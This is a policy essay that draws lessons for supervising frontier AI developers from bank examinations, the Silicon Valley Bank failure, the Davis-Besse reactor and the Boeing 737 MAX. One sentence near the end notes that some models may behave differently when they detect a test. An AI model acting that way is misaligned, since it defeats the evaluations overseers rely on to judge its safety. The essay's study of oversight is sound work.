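After federal examinations, banks reported more capital, more bad loans and lower profits. Bad loans rose and profits fell probably because banks admitted losses sooner, not because the examiners made the loans worse. This may also explain why Hirtle and colleagues found no loss of profit over a longer period, since a bank that admits a loss this year does not have to report it later.

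States whose examiners were more lenient than their federal counterparts had more bank failures. Banks with a wider gap between their state and federal ratings were also more likely to fail later. These findings are the best evidence in the two studies that strict supervision prevents failures. But a weak local economy could both make examiners lenient and cause banks to fail, so leniency may not account for the whole difference.

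Agarwal and colleagues found that state examiners were lenient mainly because they worried about the local economy, particularly unemployment. State agencies also had less money and fewer skilled staff. An AI regulator could face similar pressure if its government were trying to stay ahead of China.

Their findings are also a reason not to have a lenient regulator and a strict one take turns. Federal examiners had visited every year before the rotation began. Supervision became more lenient once they alternated with the states, partly because state examiners reversed some of the federal downgrades. If Congress let California and a federal agency examine developers in alternate years, the stricter of the two could lose influence in the same way.

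### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank mainly served technology companies. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of its customers' money into long-term securities, which lose value when interest rates rise. Most of its deposits were above the insured limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money quickly if they became worried.

The Federal Reserve reviewed its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank after the bank failed in March 2023. The review's *Executive Summary* attributes the failure first to the bank's directors and managers, but also describes how slowly supervisors acted on what they knew.

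| Date | What supervisors did |
| --- | --- |
| 2017–2020 | Cut scheduled supervision hours by more than 40 percent as the bank grew |
| 2020–2022 | Noticed weak management of interest-rate risk in three yearly examinations, but gave only informal advice |
| March 2021 | Set up a new team of about 20 people, up from 8, after the bank passed $100 billion in assets |
| November 2021 | Issued six formal findings about its ability to meet withdrawals |
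| May 2022 | Told the bank that its risk-management programme was not effective |
| August 2022 | Downgraded the bank for the first time since at least 2017, but still rated its access to cash as satisfactory |
| November 2022 | Issued a formal finding on interest-rate risk and planned another downgrade |
| 10 March 2023 | Had 31 findings still open when the bank failed, about three times as many as at similar banks |

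Supervisors had also spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have committed the bank to fixing its problems, but the bank failed before they delivered it. On 9 March customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day.

The delays had several causes. Supervisors in San Francisco could change most ratings themselves, but in practice they sought agreement from Federal Reserve Board staff in Washington. They kept gathering evidence instead of acting on what they had. The new team inherited a satisfactory rating from the old one and hesitated to contradict it so soon. Some staff also told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof.

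The last point is still in dispute. The Federal Reserve later hired a consultancy, Starling Advisory Group, to investigate again. According to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026), Starling found that the delays were not caused by the looser banking rules that followed a 2018 law or by a directive from Randal Quarles, then head of supervision. Senator Warren called the review an attempt to "rewrite history" and had earlier objected to Starling's ties to Quarles. The Federal Reserve has published only Starling's preliminary findings, so outsiders cannot yet check the evidence behind them. The law firm Davis Polk (2023) had already noted that the Federal Reserve's inspector general did not list a less assertive culture among the root causes.

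Both reviews found that supervisors knew about serious weaknesses long before the failure and that nobody was clearly responsible for acting on them. Starling also found that some staff thought it was safer to do nothing unless they were certain they were right.

Michelle Bowman, who now leads supervision at the Federal Reserve, went further in October 2026, saying that none of the 54 findings issued since 2019 had addressed the bank's core financial risks, according to The Ritz Herald's *Fed’s Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*. That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 review, where the Federal Reserve's list of open findings includes six on access to cash and one on the model the bank used to measure interest-rate risk. Bowman may mean that these findings told the bank to improve its plans and models, not to reduce the risks. If so, an AI regulator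 could make the same mistake by ordering a developer to rewrite its safety policy while a dangerous model stayed in use.

### Davis-Besse

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, normally at least two at each site. They can go almost anywhere in the plant, read its records and attend its meetings. They have to leave the site after seven years. Specialists from regional offices carry out more detailed inspections.

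In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Acid in leaking cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the reactor's high-pressure water. If the lining had burst, the plant would have had to rely on its emergency cooling systems to prevent a meltdown.

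Warning signs had appeared at Davis-Besse for years. Rust kept clogging the filters on radiation monitors, and acid deposits built up on the air coolers. A company photograph from 2000 showed rust-coloured streaks on the reactor lid. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, concluded in 2004 that the resident inspectors had known of several of these signs but had not recognised how serious they were. The commission and much of the industry had assumed that acid on the hot lid would dry into a fairly harmless powder. The commission also regarded the plant as well run.

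The commission had a late chance to find the damage. After dangerous cracks appeared at another plant in 2001, it asked the operators of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect them by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until a shutdown planned for the end of the following March. The commission's staff drafted an order to close the plant, but the commission accepted a compromise date in mid-February.

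The commission's inspector general later concluded that a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced this decision. He also found that the commission seemed to want absolute proof of danger before closing a plant, although under its rules a lack of reasonable assurance of safety was enough.

FirstEnergy had also misled the commission about its earlier inspections of the lid. In 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million and admitted that employees had made false statements. The resident inspectors worked on site but mostly did not examine the lid themselves. Supervisors based at an AI company could be misled in the same way if they read its test reports without repeating the tests.

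### The 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has far too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees had this role, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

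One new feature was software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. It relied on a single sensor at a time. Boeing later let MCAS move the tail about four times as far as in its original design. Several of the FAA officials who most needed to know did not learn of the change. Boeing assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction within about four seconds, though one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator.

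In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia, and the aircraft crashed. An FAA analysis that December estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency reminded pilots how to respond and let the fleet keep flying while Boeing prepared new software. In March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia. The two accidents killed 346 people.

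A House committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing's engineers had made faulty assumptions, its managers had concealed important information and the FAA's oversight had been grossly insufficient. It also found that FAA managers had in some cases overruled their own technical staff after Boeing objected. Indonesian investigators attributed the first crash partly to poor maintenance and the crew's response.

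In response, Congress made manufacturers disclose more about critical systems and limited what the FAA could delegate. In January 2024, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put back four bolts. Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, told senators that the agency had been "too hands off" and had relied too much on checking paperwork.

American airlines had no major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025, while manufacturers did much of their own certification work, so the MCAS case does not prove that delegation always fails. MCAS went wrong because Boeing changed a safety-critical feature and the FAA did not properly reassess it. An AI developer could cause the same problem by giving an approved model new tools or weaker safeguards without telling the regulator.

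### How companies capture their regulators

A regulator may be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the companies it oversees, because of material incentives such as the hope of a job or the fear of budget cuts. Shared culture can also lead to capture without any corruption. Officials who spend years with a company's engineers may adopt their assumptions and want their respect. The belief that acid on a hot reactor lid was fairly harmless may be an example, though regulators and companies can also make the same honest mistake. Cultural capture is a particular risk in AI because many of the people qualified to supervise developers have worked for them or have friends who do.

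The Federal Reserve's 2023 reviewers found no unethical behaviour by Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors, so caution and confusion can make supervisors as lenient as capture does. Pressure from above can have the same effect. Mint's *How Trump’s ally at the Fed is remaking bank oversight* reports, citing unnamed sources, that managers removed or sidelined some examiners after banks complained to Bowman. Bowman says she wants examinations to be fairer and concentrate on the main financial risks. But if the account is accurate, other examiners could reasonably conclude that strictness might harm their careers.

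### Do the remedies work?

Wills's longer article lists several ways to reduce capture, including moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years. Silicon Valley Bank is a rough test of rotation, because a mostly new team took over its supervision in 2021. The new team issued far more serious findings than its predecessor, which suggests that rotation helped, though it also had more than twice as many people and stricter standards to apply. It needed months to get to know the bank, and the old team's favourable rating made a downgrade harder. A new AI supervision team should therefore rate a developer afresh and overlap with the old team for a few weeks to learn what it knows.

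Separate reviewers could catch what a supervision team misses, but they failed to do so at Silicon Valley Bank. Each year, staff at the Federal Reserve Board assess how well the regional Reserve Banks supervise. From 2019 to 2022, they always rated the San Francisco Reserve Bank's supervision of large and regional banks "strong" or "effective". In 2022, they praised the team responsible for Silicon Valley Bank for its superior ability. The same staff took part in decisions about banks' ratings, so they were partly reviewing their own work. An AI regulator's reviewers should have no role in the original decisions and should retest some models themselves.

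Comparing several companies at once can also cause delay. Supervisors held back a stronger warning to Silicon Valley Bank partly because they planned a 2023 comparison of large banks' access to cash. A regulator should not wait for a wider review to finish before acting on a known problem.

Publishing findings would make it harder for a regulator to ignore a problem it has identified. Bank supervisors usually keep their findings secret, partly because publicity could start a run. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes most of its inspection reports, but publication could not help at the Davis-Besse plant, where inspectors had failed to recognise the danger. An AI regulator could publish the number of serious findings open at each developer and how long each had been open, without describing flaws that criminals could use. There seems to be no good test of whether this would speed up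 repairs.

The evidence on whether examiners favour firms that might hire them is mixed. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that state bank examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks. But Tabakovic and Wollmann, in a 2018 study of American patent examiners, found that examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. AI may be closer to the patent case because of the large pay gap between government and industry. That strengthens the argument for barring evaluators from working for companies they recently examined, but a ban would not help an evaluator whose own managers gave in to a company's complaints.

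The Federal Reserve is now trying a different remedy by making it clearer who decides. Examiners can raise concerns directly with senior supervisors in monthly reports. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026) describes a plan to supervise banks through five regions instead of twelve districts, with one accountable leader for each region. The changes address a weakness that both reviews found, but they are too recent to judge.

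### What carries over to AI?

| Feature | Large banks | Nuclear plants | Airliners | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number in the United States | Eight largest groups | Just over 50 sites | One large maker, Boeing | Five to ten developers |
| Speed of change | Months, though a run can take a day | Decades, though hidden damage can build up | About five years to certify the 737 MAX | Weeks between some updates |
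| Agreed measures of risk | Capital, bad loans and available cash | Estimated chance of damage to the reactor core | Catastrophic failures should occur less than once in a billion flight hours | None for the most serious risks |
| Physical inspection | Little use | Essential | Essential | Useful for chips and security, but not for judging a model |
| Cost of failure | Can spread through the economy | Rare but potentially enormous | Hundreds of deaths in one crash | Disputed, but potentially enormous |

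Like the other industries, frontier AI has few important companies, but a developer can change its models much faster than Boeing can change an aircraft. A developer might replace its best model twice in the seven months that supervisors spent on their agreement with Silicon Valley Bank.

The clearest lesson is that a regulator must be able to act before it has proof. In all three industries, officials had some warning of serious danger but waited for more evidence or accepted a temporary fix. Proof would be even harder to get in AI, where experts disagree about how to interpret test results. The short, expiring orders described earlier would let a regulator act while it gathered stronger evidence.

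Each serious finding should also have a deadline and one named official responsible for it. If every serious finding still open after 30 days had gone to the head of the regulator, the findings of November 2021 would have reached the top of the Federal Reserve about 15 months before Silicon Valley Bank failed. The head could still have decided to wait, but would have been responsible for that decision.

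Supervision should also grow before a company becomes dangerous. Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size under supervision designed for a smaller bank, because the stricter regime began only at $100 billion in assets. An AI regulator could start building a team when a developer orders the chips for its first frontier model, rather than when the model crosses a compute threshold.

Other lessons do not apply to AI, because it has no agreed measures of safety. American law requires bank regulators to step in when a bank's capital falls below set levels. An AI regulator would have no similar threshold for deciding when to stop a training run. Bank supervisors can also concentrate on how a bank manages risk, because they can later compare its predictions with its actual losses. An AI developer could follow an excellent process and still rely on tests that miss the danger, so its supervisors would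 need to do more of their own testing.

Even agreed measures can be misleading. Silicon Valley Bank's funding looked stable on a common measure that did not show how many of its deposits were uninsured. Boeing's safety analysis depended on an assumption about how fast pilots would react. AI supervisors should therefore question the assumptions behind any score, including scores from tests they designed themselves.

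AI is easier to test than the other industries' systems in one respect, because testers can run an exact copy of a model through thousands of simulated emergencies. They can't repeatedly corrode a working reactor or crash an airliner. The results would still depend on how realistic the simulations were, and some models may behave differently when they detect a test.

It would also be hard to tell whether AI supervision was working. Hirtle and colleagues had 2,959 quarterly observations of closely supervised banks, with comparable figures on bad loans and earnings for each. Six AI developers would produce only 240 quarterly observations in ten years, and there is no agreed AI equivalent of a bad loan. A regulator could measure how quickly companies fixed flaws and how many staged incidents they detected, but a company could do well on both and still build a dangerous model.
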